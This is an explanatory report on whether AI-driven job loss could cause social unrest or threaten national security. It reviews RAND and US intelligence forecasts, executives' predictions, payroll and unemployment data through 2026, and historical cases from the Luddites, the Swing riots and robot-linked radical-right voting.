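# AI job loss, social instability and national security

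## What RAND's 2017 report claimed, and how intelligence forecasts treat job loss

One argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger national security is that it will displace enough workers, fast enough, to cause instability that weakens a government or its ability to keep order. This worry differs from more familiar ones about autonomous weapons or cyberattacks because the harm could come from companies adopting AI, without anyone misusing it. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American policy research organization, published an early version of the argument in December 2017. US intelligence analysts had published a broader version that January.

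The argument is a chain with three links. AI removes jobs; the people who lose out turn against the political order; their anger becomes unrest or violence serious enough to endanger the state. Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Payroll data can show whether jobs are disappearing, but they cannot tell anyone whether the people who held those jobs will riot. Nor does any link follow automatically from the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has an even chance once the previous step has happened, and that the first has an even chance too. The whole chain then has one chance in eight. (It can also start in the middle. People who merely expect to lose their jobs may turn on a government before any layoffs appear in the statistics.)

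Much of the disagreement on this subject comes from using the following terms interchangeably. Displacement means losing a job, or the chance to be hired, because a machine does the work. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or change. A heavily exposed worker may still keep the job for decades. Political backlash covers lawful reactions to economic loss, such as votes for populist parties, protest or demands for regulation. Social unrest means riots, mass disruptive protest or other collective disorder. Political violence means attacks on people or property, by groups or individuals, that are meant to serve a political cause. A national security threat is a danger to the state's ability to govern, keep order or defend itself.

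The most important distinction is between backlash and unrest. Voters who remove a government over lost jobs are working within the political system. If an analyst counts their votes as a security threat, the claim that job loss threatens security becomes almost true by definition.

### The RAND report

*The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work* (2017), written for RAND by Osonde Osoba and William Welser IV, is a foresight report, which uses expert judgement to set out possible futures and does not test a hypothesis. Osoba and Welser first gathered RAND researchers from several disciplines for brainstorming and "future-casting", which means imagining how a technology might develop and what might follow. They then settled on two domains, security and the future of work, and reviewed the literature on them.

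This is a sensible way to find out what a group of informed people worries about. It doesn't show which worries are likely to come true, and a different group might well have chosen different domains.

In the report, Osoba and Welser used "national security" for risks from external actors and "domestic security" for stability risks from within. Unrest among displaced workers would fall under domestic security, but the pages on that subject cover surveillance, policing and legal rights, which have little to do with what laid-off workers might do.

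Osoba and Welser offered a framework for thinking about which jobs machines could take over. It sorts jobs by how chaotic the work is and how quickly the worker has to respond. A firefighter has seconds to decide in surroundings that change from minute to minute. An assembly worker also has to act quickly, but the parts arrive in the same order and position all day. An accountant has days to respond and works with orderly records under written rules. Low chaos makes a job a candidate for automation, so the assembly worker's manual job and the accountant's desk job are both more exposed than the firefighter's.

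The framework is a useful correction to the assumption that automation is a factory problem, but it only describes exposure. Whether an employer buys the machine depends on its price, wages, regulation and what customers will accept, and neither scale includes these factors. The framework also treats each job as a single thing, although most jobs combine different kinds of work. An accountant may spend the morning reconciling accounts and the afternoon talking a frightened client through a tax investigation.

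The same difficulty explains most of the gap between the two estimates that Osoba and Welser compare. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70 percent. They asked machine learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, trained a statistical model on those judgements, and applied it to 702 occupations. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2016, used the same 70 percent cutoff and estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk.

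The two teams disagreed about whether machines replace whole occupations or individual tasks. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, so every bookkeeper in the country had the same risk. Arntz and her co-authors used survey data on the tasks individual workers reported doing. People with the same job title often do quite different tasks, and many workers in occupations rated high-risk spent part of the week on tasks that machines handled badly. Once the estimate allowed for those tasks, most of the jobs fell below the high-risk cutoff.

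In a workforce of 150 million, roughly the size of the American one at the time, these methods give figures of about 70 million workers and about 14 million. A policymaker would plan very differently for the two. Both teams estimated what machines could technically do, not how many workers would be laid off, although people have often repeated the 47 percent as a forecast of layoffs.

Osoba and Welser concluded that forecasts of how many jobs AI will remove have a poor record. Without a reliable estimate of job losses, nobody can predict with confidence how much unrest they will cause.

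The link to security appears in the report's conclusion, under Theme 3. The concern is that an insufficient response to AI's effects could disenfranchise people, for example through lost jobs, and so "pose risks to national stability".

This claim is much weaker than a prediction of unrest. It is conditional on governments responding badly, and lost jobs are only one example of how people might come to be shut out. The outcome is a risk to stability, which could mean angry elections, riots or something worse, and the claim includes no probability or date. It would be hard to prove wrong because it concerns only what could occur, so it would still hold if governments responded badly and nothing happened. That is acceptable in a warning, which is what Osoba and Welser were issuing, but it is a reason not to cite the report as evidence that AI job loss will destabilize a country.

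The response that Osoba and Welser propose fits this modest reading. It includes openness to a basic income, a social policy under which people receive a regular payment whether or not they work. Calling unemployment a security problem can instead be used to justify surveillance or policing of the unemployed. Scholars of international relations call this treatment of a social or political issue as a security threat "securitization". Osoba and Welser used the language of stability to argue for attention to displaced workers, and their remedy does not require surveillance of those workers.

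### Security 2040 and the 2017 workshop

The RAND Center for Global Risk and Security, which was responsible for the Osoba and Welser report on AI and the future of work, was also responsible for a larger program on the long-term future called Security 2040. The report appears to have been only loosely connected to that program. The program's March 2018 brochure, *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*, does not include it among the three completed studies, on AI and nuclear war, 3D printing, and the accelerating speed of modern life (Welser co-authored the last), or the eight under way.

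The brochure discusses AI almost entirely in terms of nuclear deterrence, specifically whether better surveillance could expose hidden missiles and whether leaders might trust bad advice from a machine. It mentions displaced workers once, in connection with 3D printing, and there RAND suggested that job training might address the problem. So although RAND had just published a warning about AI, jobs and stability, in early 2018 it did not present that warning as one of the main themes of its flagship security project.

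One of the eight studies under way did address the subject. In September 2017 RAND held a workshop in New York at which nineteen participants from a range of disciplines and professions discussed what could shape the world through 2040. *Discontinuities and Distractions* (Hoehn, Parasiliti and colleagues, 2018) reports that the participants separated continuities, which surprise no one, from discontinuities, or "black swans", which people had never considered because they deemed them impossible. The most consequential discontinuities they cited were genome editing, mass migration driven by climate change, a shift in the international balance of power, and the possibility that AI could displace a significant portion of the labor force.

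The category fits badly because plenty of people had already considered mass displacement by AI, though it may have been unlikely. By September 2017, Frey and Osborne's estimate was four years old and widely known, and the National Intelligence Council had included automation in a public report. The participants also ranked possibilities by how much they would matter if they happened, so a very improbable event could rank high.

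Hoehn and colleagues also reported that workshop participants saw problems of governance in liberal democracies as the fundamental obstacle to solving the challenges of 2040. This is close to Osoba and Welser's Theme 3. In both, the danger lies less in the technology than in governments that cannot organize a response to it. If so, the political link in the chain would depend on the quality of government as much as on the number of jobs lost.

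### US intelligence foresight

The National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, had already gone further than RAND. Every four years, its Strategic Futures Group prepared a public report on the next two decades. The 2017 report, *Global Trends*, appeared in January, after the council's staff had visited more than 35 countries and sought the views of over 2,500 people.

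The council was cautious about displacement in some places and sweeping in others. It warned that automation and AI threatened to change industries faster than economies could adjust, "potentially displacing workers" and closing off the factory jobs through which poor countries have usually grown richer. Elsewhere in the same report, it said these technologies threatened "vast swaths of current jobs", including those in white-collar services. It described the political consequences without qualification, saying that slow growth together with technological disruption of job markets "will threaten poverty reduction and drive tensions within countries", and that these tensions would feed nationalism, which would lead to friction between countries.

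That sentence comes close to linking job loss to insecurity, and the word "will" makes it a definite forecast. But it pairs technology with slow growth, so readers can't tell how much tension the council would expect from automation in a booming economy. "Tension" is also vague, since it could describe either a bitter election or a riot.

The National Intelligence Council also identified a way automation could weaken a state by straining its finances. As technology substitutes for labor and pushes down wages, personal income tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy, or even shrinks. A government that depends on such taxes then has less money just as more of its citizens need help. This mechanism deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it could damage a state's capacity to govern even if displaced workers never protest.

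In his opening letter, the council's chairman, Gregory Treverton, wrote that analysts had known for decades that most governments in the Middle East were brittle, yet in 2011 some countries erupted and others did not. If specialists with decades of warning could not tell which fragile states would erupt, it is hard to see how anyone could do so for wealthy democracies facing a kind of unemployment that has not yet arrived.

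Four years later, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) was more measured about jobs. The council thought AI would probably follow the pattern of earlier waves of innovation, and expected new jobs to emerge. During the transition, however, a mismatch between the skills of people losing work and the skills that new jobs required could lengthen unemployment and make the gains more uneven. The council also cited a study in which AI would add 1.2 percent a year to global output if 70 percent of companies adopted some form of it by 2030. Countries that captured such gains could afford more public services, which would presumably ease some of the discontent that the chain from job loss to instability depends on.

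The political reaction that the National Intelligence Council tied most directly to job loss was protectionism. It expected manufacturing job losses to put pressure on governments to protect their industries from foreign competition, especially in advanced economies and in emerging ones that depend on factories. Protectionism is a very ordinary form of political backlash, as this report uses the term. The council also described people "increasingly taking to the streets", from Beirut to Bogota to Brussels, but it attributed this to a general gap between what populations want and what governments deliver. It treated employment disruption as one of several strains on governments, along with national debt and a more fragmented trading system.

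In its foreword, the council expressed reasonable confidence in its projections for economics, technology, demographics and the environment. Its analysis of how societies and states would react involved "a higher degree of uncertainty", because it depended on human choices. Job displacement therefore falls in the more confident part of the report, while backlash and unrest fall in the less certain part. Both editions also carry a notice that they represent the council's own thinking, not the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies or US policy.

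RAND's researchers, the workshop participants and the council's analysts all raised AI and jobs as a concern, but their agreement adds little evidence that the concern is correct. All of them drew on expert opinion, much of it formed in the same few years and probably from the same handful of studies. Their agreement does show that experts took the concern seriously by 2017. Foresight works well for spotting a mechanism before there are data on it, as the council did with income tax, so that others know what to measure.

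The *Global Trends* series has since ended. *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (Axios, 2025) reported that Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced a reorganization in August 2025 that would eliminate the Strategic Futures Group. A new edition had been due that year. *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* (Straight Arrow News) quotes a statement from her office saying that her team reviewed the draft and found that it violated professional standards of analysis in order to "propagate a political agenda". The decision came as AI was becoming a practical concern for employers, and it ended the only regular public document in which US intelligence analysts looked decades ahead at automation and political stability together.

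The main public document that remains, the *Annual Threat Assessment*, looks about one year ahead. The March 2026 edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) called AI a defining technology for the century and discussed its use in weapons, targeting, cyber operations and intelligence analysis, as well as the supply of advanced chips and competition with China. It said AI's impact on all industries would grow but did not mention job loss. Its pages on Europe described the opposite problem, a shortage of young workers to replace those who are retiring.

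The omission has limited significance because the assessment concentrates on the most direct and serious threats of the coming year, most of them foreign, and a slow deterioration in the American job market would be out of place there. It does show that the agencies, in their joint official assessment, did not put AI unemployment among the threats they thought most pressing in 2026.

Intelligence forecasts do treat economic hardship as relevant to security. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that limited employment opportunities in some European Union countries, together with poor social integration and contrasting cultural and religious values, had made some immigrant youth more susceptible to radicalization. It traced discontent in Iran to low growth, high inflation, mismanagement and corruption, and warned of further domestic strife there. In both cases the economic grievance is combined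 with another problem, either failed integration or a government that people already distrust, and automation plays no part.

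## Predictions of mass job loss against the employment data

Andrew Yang, an American entrepreneur who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, is one of the few prominent forecasters to have predicted disorder as well as job loss. Reason's *Put 'Humanity First,' Demands 2020 Democratic Presidential Candidate Andrew Yang* described his 2018 book, *The War on Normal People*, as essentially his campaign platform. In a 2018 New York Times interview, which WRAL TechWire also carried, Yang said that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work in "just a few years". He said 94 percent of these drivers were men, typically with a high school education or one year of college. He predicted that this innovation alone would be enough to "create riots in the street", and that retail workers, call center workers and accounting firms would be next.

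Andrew Yang's numbers varied. Axios' *Andrew Yang promises to protect American trucking industry from automation* (2019) reported his claim that at least 3 million truck drivers could lose their jobs if the country did nothing to ease the transition. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that he expected automated trucks to start taking shifts from human drivers within six to ten years. He reasoned that the industrial revolution had included mass riots, and that this one would displace jobs three to four times as fast. But he also predicted "a lot of suicides, a lot of self destruction", because he thought this had happened to manufacturing workers. Such despair is terrible, but it threatens the state much less directly than riots do. In Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018), he proposed to address job losses by paying every American $1,000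 a month, funded by a value-added tax.

The early part of Yang's forecast was wrong. Truckers did not lose a million jobs in the few years after 2018, and unemployment did not reach the Depression levels he warned of. He was closer on call centers. The workers who now seem most affected are young people in customer service and software, rather than the middle-aged men at the center of his argument about riots.

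Leaders of AI companies have mostly predicted job loss without predicting riots. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could wipe out roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites the first warning in introducing its study of payroll records. The forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to say it has failed. Amodei has since widened it in an essay from early 2026, "The Adolescence of Technology", which according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) warned of a largely unavoidable disruption of "most existing jobs" in the next few years. But "disruption" is a weaker word than "elimination", because it also covers jobs that survive with completely different tasks.

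Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has shifted his view in the opposite direction. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports him saying that he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. Both men sell the technology they are describing, which gives them unusual knowledge of what is coming but also a commercial reason to believe it is powerful.

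In January 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI would affect almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies. These figures measure exposure, like the 47 and 9 percent estimates that RAND compared in 2017. The IMF thought that roughly half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit, because AI would make the people in them more productive. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned that AI would probably worsen inequality and that governments needed to act to stop AI from stoking social tensions. In January 2026, she repeated the 40 and 60 percent figures and compared AI's effect on the labor market to a tsunami.

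### What 10 or 20 percent unemployment would mean

Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent unemployment would mean about 17 million to 34 million unemployed people in the United States. This is based on the August 2026 labor force of 169.8 million, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports and which includes everyone who has a job or is actively looking for one. In November 2026, 6.9 million people, or 4.0 percent, were unemployed, as Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows from the bureau's data. Amodei's range would therefore require roughly 10 million to 27 million more unemployed people.

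The U.S. unemployment rate has been in that range twice in recent decades. It reached 10.2 percent in October 2009, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment in October 2009* (2009). In April 2020, during the first pandemic shutdowns, it rose from 4.4 to 14.7 percent in a month, leaving 23.1 million people unemployed, according to Lambert's *20.5 million lose their jobs in April* (2020). The table applies each rate to a labor force of 170 million so that workforce growth since then does not distort the comparison.

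| | Unemployment rate | People, in today's labor force |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 6.9 million |
| Low end of Amodei's range | 10% | 17 million |
| October 2009 | 10.2% | 17.3 million |
| April 2020 | 14.7% | 25 million |
| High end of Amodei's range | 20% | 34 million |

Unemployment at the low end of the warning would match the worst month of the Great Recession, and at the high end it would be well above any rate since the 1930s. The damage also depends on how long people stay out of work. Most of the people who lost work in April 2020 expected their employers to call them back, and the unemployment rate fell quickly from 14.7 percent as businesses reopened. In October 2009, by contrast, 35.6 percent of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. If machines have taken over the work, employers will have no reason to call people back, so an AI-driven rate of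 12 percent could do more lasting damage than the higher rate of April 2020.

### The employment data to late 2026

Mass job loss does not appear in the national figures. The unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the rate fell because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million over the year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics nevertheless called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that job growth was low because few idle people were left to hire.

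The official unemployment rate counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks. In August, another 5.7 million people wanted a job but had not looked recently or were not available to start one. Adding them to both the unemployed and the labor force would raise the August rate from 4.1 to about 7.3 percent. The official rate is therefore an incomplete measure of hardship, but this group changed little that month and would exist without AI.

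In a June news report, *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, Garekar (2026) wrote that AI had already eliminated more than 115,000 jobs that year. Even if all those losses were real, they would amount to about 0.07 percent of the labor force. It is also hard to know why a company lays people off. Meta, for example, cited a pivot to AI when it cut 8,000 workers in May. Brookings noted that some observers see such announcements as a sign of what is coming, while others see "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for layoffs caused by its earlier over-hiring.

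The best evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an update of their 2025 study, used data from the payroll provider ADP. They followed the same set of employers every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at a time. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, divided them into five equal groups, and compared workers of the same age across the groups.

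Employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors therefore found no evidence of widespread job displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

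Other changes after 2022 might explain this gap. Interest rates rose, technology firms cut back after hiring too many people, and remote work changed which jobs companies could send elsewhere. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it barely changes when they adjust for exposure to interest rates. Adjusting for education makes a larger difference. In their main statistical comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts that to 9 points, and adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together cuts it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

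That could mean the market for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or it could mean that AI hurts graduates in particular, because it is good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right. Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they cannot yet answer whether AI is the cause.

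The most suggestive evidence that AI is reducing young people's employment comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model, Claude, hand over a task entirely or work on it with the model. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations where users often hand over whole tasks. In occupations where they mostly work with the model, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. Explanations based on interest rates or remote work don't predict this pattern.

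### How a cohort can lose out while unemployment stays low

Hiring has changed for young workers in exposed occupations, but they are not losing their jobs at a faster rate. Separations, which include both layoffs and resignations, have fallen since 2022, and they fell at least as much for young people in highly exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed ones.

Suppose a company employs 1,000 people and 100 of them leave each year. It normally hires 100 replacements, many of them straight from college. If it decides that AI can cover half of those openings, it will end the year with 950 staff without laying anyone off. The fifty graduates it would otherwise have hired count as displaced, but few of them will appear in the unemployment figures for long. One might take a job in a restaurant, another might stay in school, and a third might spend four extra months searching.

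Nationally, the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for about 57 percent of employment among 22-to-25-year-olds, so an 11 percent fall in those occupations cut the age group's total employment by about 6 percent. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, leaving the age group's employment down 1.9 percent. Workers of that age are less than a tenth of the sample, so their decline lowered total employment across all ages by less than 0.2 percent.

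Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland supports this account with different data. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, particularly among the young, because people in them take longer to find new work. They are not leaving or losing their jobs any faster.

Many people expected AI job losses to appear first among recent graduates. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 could face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with the four previous summers, because graduate unemployment always rises in summer. They found no spike. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly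 relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

The household survey comparison is a fair test of Fink's prediction, which failed, but a weaker test of the payroll result. The survey contains far fewer young graduates than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate effect. If AI began to reduce hiring in 2023, the earlier summers used as the baseline already include some of that reduction. A graduate who settles for a worse job also counts as employed in the survey but is missing from the exposed occupation in the payroll data.

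Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the broader American labor market was also mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, to about August 2025. The finding comes from researchers working with the Budget Lab at Yale University, who tracked how workers are distributed across occupations, reasoning that large-scale automation would shrink the most vulnerable ones. This method should detect the collapse of an occupation, but would largely miss a profession that keeps its older members and stops recruiting.

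Evidence from outside the United States is scarcer and mixed. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Danish employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, so the result is more informative than it would be in a country with strict job protection. But the data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found reduced hiring of young, exposed workers in both Britain and the United States.

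### Why many economists doubt that mass unemployment is coming

Economists who think the fear is overstated make several arguments. David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), like the team behind the 9 percent estimate, looks at tasks instead of whole jobs. A machine that takes over some of a worker's tasks may make that worker more valuable if the remaining tasks are difficult. *New Frontiers* (2024), which Autor wrote with three co-authors, estimates that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940. A 1940 forecast that counted only the jobs machines could take would have missed this new work.

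Daron Acemoglu, also at MIT, argues that AI adoption will be slow and its effects modest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he started from an estimate that about 20 percent of the work in the American economy was exposed to AI. He assumed companies would find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of that within ten years, because a machine that can do a task may still cost more than a person. Multiplying the two gives less than 5 percent of all work automated in a decade. Acemoglu still worries about inequality and about companies using AI mainly to cut labor costs.

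If companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, output per worker should be rising sharply. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026).

The last argument is about demand. Suppose AI lets one programmer do the work of two and the price of software halves. If customers then buy three times as much, companies will need more programmers than before. If they buy only a fifth more, many programmers will lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise argue that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending on how strongly demand responds. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, is sure that it will respond, and has called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", though his company sells AI chips and has a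 financial interest in the technology's adoption. The history of earlier technologies supports him for the economy as a whole, but much less so for any particular occupation.

All of these arguments depend on timing. New kinds of work took decades to appear after 1940, and Acemoglu's 23 percent figure came from a study of what it cost to automate visual tasks with the systems of the early 2020s. AI now improves substantially within months. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human needs, before a model's success rate falls to 50 percent. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software. The length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for the best public models.

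This weakens any argument based on stable employment data. The payroll figures end in June 2026, and employers usually need months or years to reorganize around a new tool, so the figures mostly reflect what older and weaker models could do. They cannot rule out a sharp shock in 2028. METR's results don't make one likely, however, because its tasks are far neater than most jobs and a model that fails half the time needs a person to check its work. The warning would become much more credible if layoffs began to rise in exposed occupations, or if experienced workers started to fall behind as young workers have. Neither has happened in the national data, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among exposed workers with degrees.

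Forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026 fall between the two camps. The institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. That milestone is much more demanding than Amodei's, because AI could eliminate millions of entry-level jobs long before it surpasses the best lawyers and engineers. Still, people who expected most office work to disappear by 2030 would probably have given earlier dates. A transition lasting two decades, unlike one lasting three years, would leave time for retraining, retirement and new kinds of work to absorb much of the loss.

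## History, elections and surveys as evidence of backlash

Machines have been putting people out of work for more than two centuries, so researchers know much more about how displaced workers react than about how many AI will displace. Much of the historical argument comes from Carl Benedikt Frey, co-author of the 47 percent estimate. In *The Technology Trap*, Frey (2019) argued that the Industrial Revolution devastated large parts of the population at first, though it brought great wealth in the long run.

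Frey distinguishes technologies that enable workers from those that replace them. In the examples from one summary of *The Technology Trap*, an internet-connected laptop makes an office worker more productive, while an industrial robot does a car factory worker's job. Frey concludes that whether a society accepts a technology that replaces workers depends on who stands to gain from it and who holds political power.

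For centuries, guilds opposed inventions that could make their members obsolete, and rulers, who mostly feared the upheaval these could cause, usually took the workers' side. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, a European think tank's review of Frey's book, gives the example of Emperor Francis I of Austria, who blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology. Britain accepted mechanization because a rising commercial class profited from machinery and had enough influence in Parliament to protect it.

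The Luddites faced this alliance between 1811 and 1816. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* describes them as skilled workers who demanded higher wages and opposed new shearing frames and mechanical looms. Parliament had ignored working people's frequent petitions to block machinery. When the Luddites smashed the machines, the government sent 12,000 troops. RIETI's *Perspectives from Around the World 144* quotes Frey's observation that Wellington took fewer men to fight Napoleon in the Peninsular War in 1808. Britain was at war with France for most of the Luddite years, so the risings hurt national defense, but they did not bring down the government.

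In 2019 Frey thought Western workers were again in the position of workers from about 1770 to 1840, when productivity rose while their incomes stagnated. He thought they might campaign to block automation before its benefits reached them, which is the "trap" in the title of *The Technology Trap*. His later view of AI is less dramatic. In a 2024 reappraisal of their earlier estimate, Frey and Michael Osborne argued that generative AI mainly makes work easier for less skilled people, so existing workers face more competition but their jobs are less likely to disappear.

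The distinction between enabling workers and replacing them is harder to apply to AI than to a power loom. A coding assistant can make a senior programmer more productive and also replace the graduate the company would have hired. The payroll records show a gap between young and experienced workers that fits this pattern.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

The Luddite risings alone can't show that machines cause unrest, because Britain had many other troubles at the time. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested the link statistically on the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832. These riots were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on authorities. Farm laborers had earned up to half their winter income by threshing grain by hand (beating it out of its husks). A horse-powered threshing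 machine made each worker about five times as productive, so farmers needed far fewer of them.

Caprettini and Voth searched almost 119,000 newspaper issues for advertisements mentioning threshing machines and added machines listed in farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 26.1 percent of those with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

That comparison could mislead because farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or because something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects riots only by changing how many machines farmers bought. Early machines paid off only for wheat, and heavy clay made wheat harder to grow in Britain. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines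 as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer than half as many riots. Heavy soil was unrelated to unrest before 1830, to population density and to spending on poor relief, so it is less likely that some other cause linked to soil explains the difference in riots.

Each extra threshing machine led to about 6.5 more riots in a parish, when the average parish had 0.3. Without the instrumental variable, the estimate is below 0.4. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because the sources missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one, so each recorded machine probably represents several others.

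Machines were also only part of the cause. The harvest was poor in 1830, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium reached the countryside. In parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could look for other work, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in parishes further away. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. (Neither of these comparisons uses the soil instrument, so both are less secure than the main result.)

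The difference between near and distant parishes suggests that the number of jobs lost to AI will be a poor predictor of unrest unless we also know what other work is open to the people who lost them. A graduate who can't get a software job when unemployment is 4 percent has more options than a thresher in a remote village did.

Caprettini and Voth gave reasons for not applying their result directly to the present. Threshing was the main source of winter income for the largest group of workers in most English counties. Threshing machines took that income away quickly and created no skilled jobs, whereas more recent technologies have spread gradually and displaced smaller groups. Caprettini and Voth wrote that unrest over technological unemployment has so far been rare, but warned that this calm "is not inevitable". If Dario Amodei's unemployment forecast came true, the shock would be more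 like the one from threshing machines than the one from office computers.

Even so, 86 percent of parishes had no riot, and the state survived. Army units put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities never carried out. The riots did help bring about a period of political reform. They are good evidence that displacement can cause serious disorder, but much weaker evidence that it can bring down a government.

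### When the losers can vote and claim benefits

Few of the Luddites or Swing rioters could vote. *We have been here before*, in the South African business magazine *Acumen*, calls this the big difference between their time and the present, and points out that British voters had to meet a property requirement even after the reform of 1867. A displaced worker today can help vote out a government without risking prison. The vote plausibly reduces rioting, although people who have it do sometimes riot. The comparison can't prove this effect, because modern democracies also differ from the England of 1830 in wealth, policing and many other ways.

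Welfare benefits seem to be a weaker safeguard against backlash than the vote. England already had a welfare system, the Poor Laws, at the time of the 1830 riots, and discontent with it is one explanation historians have proposed for them. According to research reviewed in *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), welfare payments in modern Europe have not stopped workers who lose out to technology from moving toward populist parties. Jacobs suggests that these workers have lost status and purpose as well as income, and that payments replace only the income.

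### Robots and the radical right

Voting is the most thoroughly studied form of political backlash. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examined 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. It did not rely on voters' current jobs, because these can hide the effects of automation. For example, a man who would once have worked in a car plant may be driving a van because the plant stopped hiring.

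They started instead with employment patterns from before the robots arrived, which they used to estimate how likely someone of a given age, sex, education and region would have been to work in each occupation. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do that occupation, added the results, and combined the total with the pace at which the country was adopting robots. Suppose that men like the van driver once had a 40 percent chance of doing assembly work, which scores 0.8 for ease of automation, and a 60 percent chance of driving, which scores 0.3. His vulnerability is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.5, and it counts for more in years when his country installs robots quickly. This method includes people whom companies never hired, the same group that AI seems to be affecting now.

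A government that subsidizes its factories might speed up robot adoption and also change how factory workers vote. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the research, therefore used the pace of adoption in other countries as an instrument for adoption at home. Better and cheaper robots spread everywhere, but a French subsidy should have little effect on how fast Sweden installs them, so adoption abroad should reflect progress in the technology rather than French politics. The method is less able to rule out the effects of events that hit all of western Europe at once, such as the 2008 financial crisis.

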